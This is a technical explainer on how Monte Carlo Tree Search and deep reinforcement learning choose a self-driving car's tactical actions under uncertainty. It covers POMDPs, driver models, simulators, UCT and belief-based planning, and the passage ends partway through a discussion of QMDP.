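# Monte Carlo Tree Search and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Choosing a Self-Driving Car's Actions under Uncertainty

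## What does a self-driving car have to decide, and what does it not know?

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) measure the surroundings, and the software uses these measurements to control steering, acceleration and braking. To do this, it must decide what the car will do over the next few seconds, such as whether to keep its lane, change lanes, wait at a junction or go. Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) and deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) are two ways to make this choice. MCTS simulates many possible continuations of the drive while the car is on the road, while deep RL trains a neural network in simulation beforehand. Both methods model driving mathematically as a long series of choices made with incomplete information.

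The ego vehicle is the car whose actions the software chooses. Hoel's 2021 doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, splits the driving task into three levels. At the strategic level, the car plans its route. At the tactical level, it adapts that plan to current traffic, for example by choosing when to change lanes or whether to stop at an intersection. At the operational level, it works out the exact trajectory and controls the actuators. If the route calls for an exit two kilometres ahead, the car makes a tactical decision about whether to move in behind the lorry on the right now or pass it first, and then an operational decision about how far to turn the wheel. Hoel regarded low-level control as a mature field by 2021 and tactical decisions in complex traffic as much less explored.

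### Driving as a sequence of choices

Researchers usually model the tactical task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Time is divided into steps, often of about a second. At each step, the state *s* consists of the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and every nearby vehicle, and the layout of the lanes. The car takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. This is the Markov property. It requires the state to include speeds as well as positions, because the vehicles' next positions depend on both.

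The list of actions can be short. In one of Hoel's highway experiments, the software chose only whether to stay in the lane, move left or move right, while a simple formula controlled the speed. Another version had six actions, including gentle braking at 2 m/s² and hard braking at 9 m/s².

After each step the car receives a reward *r*, a number that scores that step of driving. Hoel's agents earned a positive reward in proportion to their speed, a negative one for a collision or for leaving the road, and a small negative one for each lane change, to keep them from weaving. The car should maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

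return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.95 and one-second steps, a collision penalty of −10 ten seconds ahead counts as about −6 now, which is enough to justify giving up some speed. With γ = 0.5, the same penalty would count as about −0.01, and almost any gain in speed would outweigh it.

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. "Change left whenever the car ahead is slower and the left lane is free" is a policy, and so is a neural network with millions of parameters. The value function V(s) gives the return the car can expect from state *s* if it follows a given policy. Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the car takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy afterwards. With the exact Q for the best policy, the car could simply pick the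 action with the highest value, so most of the effort in both MCTS and deep RL goes into estimating Q.

The reward has to be chosen carefully. If it counts only speed, the best policy is reckless, and if it only penalises crashes, the best policy is to stay parked. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, notes that rewards for driving often combine objectives that may contradict one another, and Hoel calls balancing safety and efficiency a complex issue in its own right.

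### What the sensors leave out

An MDP assumes that the car has access to the full state, which it never has on a road. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption and adds a set of possible observations and a model of how likely each observation is in each state. Formally, a POMDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ, Ω, O).

| Part | Meaning | Example: merging on a motorway |
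|---|---|---|
| S | possible states, including their hidden parts | all positions and speeds, and whether the driver behind the gap is courteous |
| A | actions | keep lane, change left, brake |
| T | probability of the next state, given state and action | chance that this driver slows down once the ego vehicle edges over |
| R | reward for a step | credit for speed, large penalty for a crash |
| γ | discount factor | 0.95 per second |
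| Ω | possible observations | measured positions and speeds |
| O | probability of an observation, given the new state and the action | chance of reading a 20-metre gap when the true gap is 22 metres |

Nobody can write down T and O as explicit formulas for real traffic. However, Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* that many solution methods need only samples. A generative model is enough for these methods. It is a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns one randomly drawn next state and observation.

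Other people's intentions are the most important hidden part of the state in this literature. Bouton, Kochenderfer and Cosgun (2017) name the behaviour of other drivers as an important source of uncertainty in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, and no sensor measures a driver's plan to turn or willingness to yield. Occlusion is a different problem, because a parked van may hide a pedestrian and the car has to allow for road users that may not exist. Sensor noise adds errors to what the car does detect.

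Even with a perfect view of the present, a self-driving car could not be sure what will happen next, because the same driver in the same situation sometimes brakes and sometimes does not. This uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, is called aleatoric. Hoel distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's lack of experience. For example, a network trained only on motorways has no sound basis for its choice at a roundabout, however clear the view. More training can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The POMDP tuple has no entry for lack of experience, because T and O describe the world, not how well a network has learned to drive in it. Usage of the terms varies. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, apply "epistemic" to doubt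 about another driver's intent, because the car can reduce that doubt by watching.

### Keeping a belief

Since the car cannot read off the true state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden parts of the situation. Each new observation changes the belief through Bayes' rule. Take a driver in the target lane who is either courteous or not, and let the ego vehicle start with a probability of 0.5 for each. A courteous driver opens a gap with probability 0.6, any other driver with probability 0.2. Now a gap opens:

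P(courteous | gap) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The belief that the driver is courteous has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. If no gap had opened, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.8 in place of 0.6 and 0.2 would have lowered it to one third. Even after the gap opens, there is still a one in four chance that the driver is the other type and may close it again.

In a POMDP the policy therefore maps beliefs, not states, to actions. Updating the belief takes one line of arithmetic for one driver of two possible types, but becomes unmanageable with ten vehicles and continuous speeds. Researchers often use a particle filter instead, which keeps a large set of guesses at the hidden state and gives more weight to those that fit the latest observations. Many reinforcement learning systems skip the belief and feed the network the last few observations, in the hope that this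 short history contains enough information to choose an action.

A car's actions can also improve its belief. Mustafa and colleagues describe a driver who inches forward at a merge and watches whether the neighbouring car yields or holds its speed. An ideal POMDP policy would do this without an added reward for gathering information, because better information leads to better choices and a higher return a few seconds later. Finding that policy is nearly always intractable, so planners use approximate methods.

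### Rules, forecasts and the reactions of others

The older approach is to write the behaviour by hand as a state machine, with one module for each kind of situation. Carnegie Mellon University's team used it to win the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars in a closed-off town. It works as long as engineers can list the situations in advance, and Hoel thinks it is unlikely to scale to the diversity of ordinary roads. A second common design forecasts where everyone else will go and then plans a path for the ego vehicle through the forecast. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), this separation makes a system simpler to design and lets engineers evaluate each module by itself. However, the forecast stays the same whatever the ego vehicle does. In dense traffic the forecast contains no gap, so the planner waits for one, even though a gap would have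 appeared if the ego vehicle had started to move over. Roboticists call the extreme case the frozen robot problem.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTERACT* that a better forecast does not fix this, because the link from the ego vehicle's plan to other people's behaviour is still missing. Frequent replanning helps somewhat, since each new forecast starts from the current traffic. The POMDP includes the link because its transition model T takes the ego vehicle's action as an input. But Mustafa and colleagues warn that a planner that models others as merely responding to the ego vehicle may drive too aggressively, because it predicts that everyone will get out of the way.

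How much it matters to predict other road users' reactions to the self-driving car depends on the traffic. On nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, Distelzweig and colleagues found that the strongest earlier planners that considered other road users assumed each would continue at constant velocity. Their own planner, which predicts how others would react to each of several possible intentions of the self-driving car, did better, with the largest gains in interactive scenes. Such scenes are rare in recorded driving, which is mostly lane keeping, so an average over all scenes can understate the problem at a busy merge.

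### Simulated drivers: IDM and MOBIL

Simulating drivers' reactions requires rules for how people drive. The two most common rules in this field are a car-following formula and a lane-change formula, both simple enough to run for dozens of vehicles at once.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) governs speed. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, built it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. A driver's acceleration is

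a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

where *v* is the current speed, *v₀* the speed the driver would like to hold, *a* the maximum acceleration, *s* the gap to the car in front and *s\** the gap the driver wants. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up, ever more gently, until it reaches *v₀*. As the real gap shrinks towards the desired one, the last term cancels the acceleration, and below that the car brakes. The desired gap has three ingredients: a minimum distance at standstill, a distance that grows with speed (so many seconds behind the car in front), and an extra margin when the driver is closing in on a slower car. At 20 m/s, with a 2-metre minimum and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a driver wants 32 metres. If the car ahead is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to about 67 metres for a driver with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s².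 In an emergency IDM drivers brake harder than is comfortable, and in single-lane traffic they do not crash.

MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", decides when a simulated driver changes lane. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (Treiber and Kesting, 2010) describes its two tests. For safety, the car that would end up behind in the new lane must not have to brake harder than a set limit. To test whether the change is worthwhile, MOBIL uses IDM to compute the driver's gain in acceleration, adds the gains and losses of the two affected followers multiplied by a politeness factor, and allows the change only if the total exceeds a small threshold. Suppose the driver gains 0.5 m/s², the followers together lose 0.7 m/s², and the threshold is 0.2 m/s². If the politeness factor is 0, the total is 0.5 and the driver changes lane, but raising the factor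 to 0.5 reduces the total to 0.15, so the driver stays.

Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that IDM drivers overreact when another car cuts in closely, and that MOBIL leaves out all the preparation people make for a lane change, such as adjusting speed to meet a gap. Test results also need caution, because IDM and MOBIL often serve as both the simulated traffic and the baseline to beat, and sometimes as the planner's internal model of other drivers too. Hoel and colleagues used the same driver models for the simulated highway and the planner's look-ahead, so the planner's model matched the traffic more closely than it would on a real road.

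### Testing a driver that changes its own future

The easiest way to test a planner is open-loop evaluation, which compares its planned path with the recorded path of a human driver. The plan does not affect what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the simulator carries out the plan, and the planner makes its next decision from wherever the ego vehicle ends up.

Measuring a plan by its distance from a recorded drive can favour a dangerous plan over a safer one. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), which announces a driving challenge run jointly with NVIDIA, gives the example of a drive recorded at 100 km/h. A planner that slows to 70 km/h in its lane is on average 18.75 metres from the recording. One that keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, is on average 0.90 metres from it. By distance alone, the swerve scores about twenty times better.

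Small errors also accumulate when a planner's own actions determine where the car goes next. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on nuPlan and found that those with higher open-loop scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores. A small learned network scored 86 out of 100 in open loop but 54 in closed loop with reactive traffic, where it could drift off the road as its errors built up. Plain IDM, steering along the lane centre, scored 38 in open loop and 77 in closed loop. More recent open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better by checking for collisions and progress instead of measuring distance to a recorded drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop driving. However, that figure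 is based on only eight methods, some of which rank differently on the two measures, and the collision part of the score alone has a correlation of only 0.45. Open-loop testing is least reliable for dangerous situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in which two well-known learned planners, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 89 and 93 per cent of runs respectively.

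Three simulators recur in the research on MCTS and deep RL, and a "score" means something different in each.

CARLA renders artificial towns with a game engine and sends the car along set routes through scripted incidents. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. One collision with a pedestrian halves the score, and running one red light cuts it to 71 per cent of its value. This formula took effect in March 2025, after entrants found that under the older one they could score higher by stopping partway than by finishing the route.

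nuPlan starts its simulations from real recordings, 1,282 hours of them from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. As Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, set it out, the closed-loop score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by factors that can drop to zero for a collision the ego vehicle caused, for leaving the drivable area or for failing to make progress. The other vehicles either replay the recording or follow IDM; pedestrians and cyclists always replay it.

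*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), from Waymo and Google DeepMind, also starts from real recordings, in nine-second pieces, and runs on the graphics processors that researchers use to train networks. It provides separate measures, rather than one total, for progress along the route, collisions, leaving the road or the route, and movements that a real car could not make.

The simulated traffic remains a weak point. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human driver's path in nuPlan, it scored 94 among recorded vehicles but only 80 among IDM vehicles, which did not move as the real ones had. Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can overfit to simulated drivers, learning habits that work only against them. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM vehicles with learned ones whose behavior is more varied and humanlike.

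## How does Monte Carlo Tree Search compare possible driving actions?

With a generative model of traffic, the simplest way to compare driving actions is to simulate each one many times. The software starts from the current traffic, takes an action such as moving left, simulates the next few seconds and records the return. After a few hundred of these rollouts per action, it picks the action with the highest average return. This method wastes time on bad actions because it simulates every action equally often, even one that ends in a crash in each of its first twenty rollouts. MCTS, which programmers first developed for the board game Go, keeps the results of earlier rollouts in a tree and uses them to choose what to simulate next.

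Assume for now that the car knows the full state, including how each nearby driver behaves.

### Four steps, repeated many times

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a two-lane motorway behind a slow lorry, and another car is approaching from behind in the left lane. The ego vehicle can keep its lane, move left or brake. Each node of the tree stands for a traffic situation, and each branch for an action that leads to a new situation. The root is the traffic as it is now. One simulation has four steps:

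1. Selection. Starting at the root, the algorithm picks an action at each node, favouring actions that have done well so far and actions it has rarely tried. It might pick "move left" at the root and "keep lane" in the situation that follows.
2. Expansion. When it picks an action that it has not yet tried in that situation, it runs the generative model for one step and adds the resulting situation to the tree as a new node.
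3. Simulation. From the new node, a simple fixed rule called the rollout policy drives the ego vehicle until a crash or the end of the planning horizon. The discounted sum of the rewards gives a rough value for the new node.
4. Backing up. The algorithm returns to the root along the same path. At each node it computes q = r + γq′, where r is the reward for the step taken there and q′ is the result from the node below. It then adds one to the visit count of the action and updates the action's mean return.

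Suppose the algorithm has tried moving left from the root 29 times, with a mean return of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the thirtieth try, the ego vehicle ends up behind another slow car, and the return is 0.37. The new mean is (29 × 0.67 + 0.37) / 30 = 0.66.

This mean includes returns from both good and bad continuations. Early on, many continuations are poor because the search has not yet found good actions to take after moving left. As it finds better ones, it selects them more often, and the mean moves towards the return the ego vehicle would get by driving well after the move.

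When the search time runs out, the car takes the root action with the highest mean return or the one with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable, because one lucky rollout can raise the mean of an action that the search has rarely tried. The car takes only this first action, then observes the traffic again and starts a new search.

### The UCT rule

Selection needs a rule for dividing the simulations among the actions. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took theirs from the bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), treats every node as a separate bandit problem and picks the action with the highest value of

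Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the mean return so far from action *a* in situation *s*. N(s) is the number of visits to that situation, and N(s,a) is the number of those visits in which the search tried *a*. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others. The constant *c* sets the size of the bonus.

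With c = 0.5 and 100 visits to the root, the motorway example might look like this:

| Action | Visits | Mean return | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 60 | 0.70 | 0.139 | 0.839 |
| Move left | 30 | 0.66 | 0.196 | 0.856 |
| Brake | 10 | 0.50 | 0.339 | 0.839 |

The next simulation starts by moving left, although keeping the lane has the higher mean. If that simulation returns only 0.20, the score for moving left drops to 0.838. Braking then has the highest score, 0.840, just ahead of keeping the lane, so the search tries braking next. If time ran out at this point, the car would still keep its lane, because that action has the most visits and the highest mean.

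The choice of *c* can change which action is simulated next. With c = 0.1, the value Hoel and colleagues used for plain search, keeping the lane would have the highest score in the table and be simulated next. With c = √2, the value used in *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi, 2025), braking would have the highest score by a wide margin. The constant also has to fit the scale of the returns. If a crash scores −10 and *c* is 0.5, an action whose first simulation ends in a crash will in practice never be simulated again, even if the crash was a fluke. Kocsis and Szepesvári handled this by scaling each reward to between 0 and 1 and multiplying the bonus by the number of steps.

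They also proved that, with a limited horizon and a finite set of actions, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. *POLY-HOOT*, a later paper on planning in continuous spaces, objects that the proof relies on an assumption about the bandit rule that is unlikely to hold in general, and credits a 2019 analysis, which uses a different bonus, as the first complete one. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of tree search for decisions made on the spot. This argument deserves weight because the bandit rule limits a gambler's losses over all plays, whereas a simulated crash only uses computing time and only the final choice affects the car. Even so, UCT and its variants remain the usual choice in driving research.

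### Continuous positions and speeds

UCT depends on returning to the same situations. In Go, placing a stone on a given board always leads to the same next board, but in traffic, positions and speeds are continuous, and a realistic model adds some randomness to how other drivers accelerate. After "move left", the car behind may be 20.13 metres away in one simulation and 20.47 metres away in the next. The 30 visits to "move left" would produce 30 different situations with one visit each. The tree would be very wide and one layer deep, and the search would learn nothing about what to do after moving left. As Kocsis and Szepesvári noted, UCT does no better than plain sampling when the search rarely reaches the same situation twice.

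Progressive widening fixes this by capping the number of next situations stored under an action at k·N^α, where N is the number of visits to that action. Below the cap, the algorithm samples a new situation from the generative model. At the cap, it picks one of the stored situations at random and continues from there. Hoel and colleagues used k = 1 and α = 0.3. With these values, 30 visits allow two next situations, 100 visits allow three and 2,000 visits allow nine. The 30 visits to "move left" are now split between two situations, so each gets enough visits to start comparing follow-up actions.

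The two constants control the tradeoff between search depth and the variety of outcomes considered. If they are too large, the tree becomes wide and shallow again. If they are too small, the search may evaluate "move left" using only two samples in which the car behind slows down, and miss the case in which it speeds up. If the actions are also continuous, such as any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s², the same method can limit how many the search considers.

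Some driving planners avoid the problem by removing chance from the model. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a planner from the self-driving company Motional, computes only one next situation for each action. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) does the same in simulations of a future motorway where automated cars use the full width of a road without lanes. The tree then grows deep without progressive widening. However, the model treats a driver who might brake as certain either to brake or not to brake.

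### Choosing the actions and the time step

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Tomov and colleagues consider only the car's speed along its lane. Their planner chooses among five levels of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) every half second for up to eight seconds. Those 16 choices allow about 153 billion sequences, of which the planner simulates 400. It can do this because ruling out a bad first action also rules out every sequence that starts with it. Kocsis and Szepesvári pointed out that a search that can ignore half the actions at every step halves its work with each step. Over 16 steps, this reduces the work by a factor of about 65,000.

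A larger set of actions allows finer control but makes the tree shallower. Peridis and colleagues combine five forward accelerations with three sideways ones, giving 15 actions every quarter of a second. Four steps allow 50,625 sequences, and their trees rarely grew deeper than that even with many simulations, so the search compared alternatives for only about the first second. A small set can leave out manoeuvres that the vehicle needs. If a truck can reach its exit only by slowing down and moving in behind a line of cars, a planner that chooses only among lanes will not find that manoeuvre.

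In another approach, each branch stands for a whole manoeuvre. The planner in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) searches over these "macro actions" and at each node considers only those that the situation allows. A few branches then cover many seconds of driving, but within the search the car cannot switch to another manoeuvre before finishing the current one.

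The length of the time step is a similar compromise. In the simulations by Hoel and colleagues, a step lasts 0.75 seconds and a lane change takes two steps, so the planner can still abort one halfway. With longer steps, the planner reacts more slowly and can miss collisions. A car crossing a junction at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres in half a second, more than its own length, so a planner that checks for overlap only at the end of each step could miss a crash. Halving the step reduces this risk but doubles the number of choices needed to look equally far ahead.

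### How far ahead to look

If a planner's horizon is too short, it misses the later consequences of an action. Essalmi and colleagues, from the French research institute Inria and the car-parts supplier Valeo, built their planner to address this. They tested it in simulation on a two-lane road with a 50 km/h limit, where the car ahead was driving at 20 km/h. In one scenario the left lane was about to end, and in the other the self-driving car needed to take an exit. Their earlier planner, which looked five seconds ahead, overtook in both scenarios, getting stuck in the ending lane in the first and missing the exit in the second. At 50 km/h a car covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so the earlier planner could not consider anything farther away when deciding whether to overtake.

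The new planner searches over six actions: change left, change right, accelerate, hold speed, decelerate and stop. It gives each new situation a score between 0 and 1 for safety, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, instead of running a rollout. It stops at 50 nodes or after one second. Fifty nodes are enough to cover every sequence of two actions, but the few left over can extend only a few branches further. In both scenarios the planner stayed behind the slow car, kept out of the ending lane and reached the exit.

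The evidence is thin, though. Essalmi and colleagues chose scenarios that suit a long horizon and compared the planner with their own previous method. They reported the paths the car took, not success or collision rates over many runs. They did not try a longer fixed horizon, which might have solved both cases without a tree. They also left interaction with other road users and tests on a real car for future work.

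Predictions of traffic get worse with every second the search looks ahead, so Peridis and colleagues divide the crash penalty by the number of steps to the crash. Their penalty of 10 becomes 5 for a crash two steps ahead and 2 for a crash five steps ahead. The search also needs a value for simulations that reach the horizon without a crash or an arrival. The 2020 planner with macro actions uses either a constant or an estimate of what remains to be done. With a constant, a simulation that ends just short of the exit in the correct lane scores the same as one that ends in the wrong lane.

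### How to play out the rest of the drive

Once a simulation goes beyond the tree built so far, a rollout policy chooses the actions. A random policy is the easiest to write. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Behavior Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2023) use one that picks accelerations at random and never changes lane. Random driving can make a good first action look bad, because the ego vehicle may later hit something that any driver would have braked for. It also makes the results noisy. Peridis and colleagues found that their search chose different "best" actions in identical situations. When they trained a neural network to predict the search's choice, it was right 72 per cent of the time with random rollouts of up to six steps, and 95.8 per cent with single-step rollouts. They attribute the difference to the randomness of the longer rollouts.

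Rollouts give better estimates when they use a sensible driver model. In tests with plain search, Tomov and colleagues compared rollouts in which the ego vehicle held its speed with rollouts in which it followed the IDM car-following formula. The IDM rollouts improved both safety and progress. A car that holds its speed will hit any vehicle that brakes in front of it, so constant-speed rollouts exaggerate the danger of following another vehicle.

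A rollout policy can also produce sensible driving without steering towards the goal. Hoel and colleagues placed a truck in the leftmost of four lanes, 1,000 metres before an exit on the right. Plain MCTS with 2,000 simulations per decision reached the exit in 70 per cent of test runs, compared with 54 per cent for a driver that followed IDM and moved right whenever it was safe. In one situation where the search failed, the truck was 300 metres from the exit and had to slow down before making three lane changes. The reward for reaching the exit was 19, far more than the 0.03 penalty for a lane change. However, the rollouts used IDM and MOBIL with the settings of an ordinary driver, which did not direct the truck towards the exit. A simulation could therefore earn the reward only if the tree contained most of the manoeuvre, and the tree never grew deep enough. Changing lane brought only the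 penalty in the simulations, so the truck stayed in its lane.

### How well search drives without a learned policy

The planners differ in most of these choices, as well as in how they model other vehicles:

| Planner | Actions | Beyond the tree | Other vehicles in the model | Simulations per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel and colleagues | 5: lane changes and cruise-control settings | IDM and MOBIL | react according to IDM and MOBIL | 2,000 |
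| Wen and colleagues | lane changes and several rates of acceleration | random speed changes | motion known exactly | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 5 levels of jerk | IDM | follow a fixed forecast | 400 |
| Essalmi and colleagues | 6 manoeuvres | direct score, no rollout | predicted, without interaction | until the tree has 50 nodes |
| Peridis and colleagues | 15 accelerations | random actions | hold their speed | 30 to 1,000 |

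Wen and colleagues tested their 2023 planner in MATLAB with five other vehicles in each scene. The planner minimises a penalty that rises with the ego vehicle's closeness to other vehicles, the square of its jerk, its distance from a local goal and the number of lane changes. In the tests, the planner received an accurate map and the exact positions and future paths of the other vehicles, and the ego vehicle carried out every command perfectly.

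| Scenario | Near-optimal solutions, 1,000 → 3,000 simulations | Collisions, 1,000 → 3,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 52% → 64% | 17.3% → 4.3% |
| Motorway exit | 95% → 97% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Driving straight on | 100% → 99.7% | 0% → 0% |

The planner knew the future movements of every other car, so unexpected movements cannot explain the crashes in the left turn. Collisions fell steadily as the number of simulations increased and were still falling at 3,000, which suggests that most of them happened because the search had not found a safe sequence of actions in time. Only a few sequences worked, because the car had to change lanes and then accelerate into a short gap. Wen and colleagues did not run any other planner on these scenarios, so their results do not show whether MCTS was better than simpler methods. The results would probably be worse with real sensors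 and predictions.

Other studies have compared tree search with simple rule-based drivers. On an open highway without an exit, Hoel and colleagues found that plain MCTS drove faster on average than an IDM/MOBIL driver, but 12 per cent of its actions were lane changes, compared with about 5 per cent for the rule-based driver. Tomov and colleagues ran their tree search on 7,051 nuPlan scenarios from Las Vegas, with a learned forecast of other traffic but no learned policy for the ego vehicle. The search caused collisions in about 1 per cent of scenarios and covered 96 per cent of the human driver's progress, while IDM caused collisions in about 2 per cent and covered 90 per cent. In 134 scenarios where another car cut in abruptly at close range, the car using tree search collided in 31 per cent.

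### When the traffic model is wrong

A driving simulator has to predict how other people will behave, whereas a Go simulator only has to apply fixed rules. Any error in those predictions affects the mean returns used to choose an action. Suppose that moving left returns 0.80 if the car behind makes room and 0.10 if it does not, and that keeping the lane returns 0.70. If simulated drivers make room 95 per cent of the time, moving left has an expected return of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765, so the car moves left. If real drivers make room only 70 per cent of the time, the true expected return is 0.59, and the car should have stayed in its lane. More simulations do not correct this error, because they bring the estimate closer to 0.765 rather than 0.59. Search can even make the problem worse, because it looks for the action with the highest estimated return and so tends to find actions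 whose returns the model overestimates.

Peridis and colleagues show what happens when the model leaves out something important. In one version of their planner, each vehicle took account of the cars ahead and behind, and in another only of the cars ahead. They simulated an hour of traffic on a 500-metre stretch of road, with every vehicle running its own search. The figures are average numbers of collisions:

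| Traffic and simulations per decision | Cars ahead and behind | Cars ahead only |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 vehicles per hour, 100 simulations | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| 5,400 vehicles per hour, 500 simulations | 0 | 3.8 |
| 5,400 vehicles per hour, 1,000 simulations | 0 | 3.8 |
| 9,400 vehicles per hour, 1,000 simulations | 0 | 25.8 |

In the lighter traffic, the version that ignored cars behind had as many collisions with 1,000 simulations per search as with 500. At 12,000 vehicles per hour, it caused so many crashes that the traffic simulation could not continue. The version that considered cars behind had no collisions at either traffic level with 500 simulations or more.

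The model of the ego vehicle can also be wrong. The planner by Tomov and colleagues assumed that the car had carried out its previous command. When they connected it to a slower control program, it could plan several times before the car responded. They suspect that the planner commanded a little more braking each time, as if the earlier commands had taken effect, until the control program caught up and braked hard. In road tests, the car braked harshly about every 5 miles with this program and about every 9 miles with a faster one, though each figure comes from little more than 60 miles of driving.

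Planning with a fixed forecast of traffic tends to make the car too hesitant, while assuming that other drivers will give way tends to make it too bold. The highway tests by Hoel and colleagues could not reveal these errors because the planner used the same driver models as the simulated traffic.

Frequent replanning reduces the harm from wrong forecasts. Peridis and colleagues assumed that every neighbour would hold its speed, which was often false, yet the better version of their planner eliminated collisions. It chose a new action every quarter of a second and earned a higher reward for keeping a safe distance, as did all the cars around it. Replanning helps less once the car has started a manoeuvre that is hard to reverse, such as pulling out in front of oncoming traffic. A planner can also use several forecasts. The 2020 planner with macro actions draws a possible goal and path for each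 other vehicle at the start of every simulation, so an action's mean return reflects several things those drivers might do.

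## How does the search allow for what other drivers intend and what the car cannot see?

The searches described so far start from a situation the car knows completely. On a real road, the car has only a belief about the other drivers and whatever is out of sight. It has to estimate what those drivers are like, then search in a way that accounts for its uncertainty.

### Estimating driver types with particles

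Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, describe each driver by eight settings of the IDM and MOBIL formulas. Their most timid driver wants to travel at 27.8 m/s, two seconds behind the car in front. The most aggressive driver wants to travel at 38.9 m/s with a one-second gap, and gives no weight to the drivers it cuts off. The self-driving car can measure speeds and positions but not these settings.

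To estimate them, the car runs a particle filter for each vehicle nearby. A particle is one complete guess at the eight numbers, and the filter keeps 1,000 of them. Every 0.75 seconds it does the following:

1. It draws 1,000 particles from the old set, picking those with higher weights more often.
2. It uses IDM and MOBIL to simulate what a driver with each particle's settings would have done since the last update, with a little random acceleration.
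3. It compares the simulated speed with the measured one and gives the particle a weight of exp(−e²/2σ²), where *e* is the error and σ is 0.5 m/s. If the simulated driver ended up in the wrong lane, it multiplies the weight by 0.2.

A particle wrong by 0.5 m/s gets a weight of 0.61, and one wrong by 1.5 m/s gets 0.011. After a few updates, most of the remaining particles fit the driver's recent behaviour. The filter also adds random noise to a tenth of the particles, because otherwise they could all become copies of a few early ones.

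The filter can estimate only the traits that a driver's behaviour reveals. In these simulations most drivers travel close to their desired speed, so the filter soon gives a good estimate of that speed but little information about following distance or politeness, which determine how the driver will react to a merging car. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) describes the same difficulty at intersections, where aggressive and cautious drivers may follow similar paths until the self-driving car arrives. Its method uses a neural network trained on labelled examples to classify drivers by type, instead of relying on predicted paths alone.

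### Three ways to plan with a belief

Suppose the filter gives a probability of 0.75 that the driver behind a gap will yield. Merging is worth +1 if the driver yields and −100 if not, and waiting is worth 0.

A planner that uses only the most likely state assumes the driver will yield. It compares +1 for merging with 0 for waiting, so it merges. The 2019 planner by Hoel and colleagues also searches with only its most likely particle. A planner that averages over the belief gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−100) = −24.25 for merging, so it waits.

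Averaging goes wrong when the car could find out more. Suppose the gap stays open and the car can decide again every second, with a discount factor of 0.95. The car can also edge towards the lane line, which reduces its reward by 0.1 but reveals whether the driver will yield. Waiting reveals nothing.

The usual form of averaging, called QMDP, computes the best return for each first action and possible driver type as if the car knew the type, then averages over the types. This assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step, whatever the car does. Waiting therefore has a value of 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71, because the car is assumed to know a second later whether merging is safe. Edging over is assumed to bring the same knowledge but lowers the return by 0.1, so its value is only 0.61. The car waits, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at the next step.

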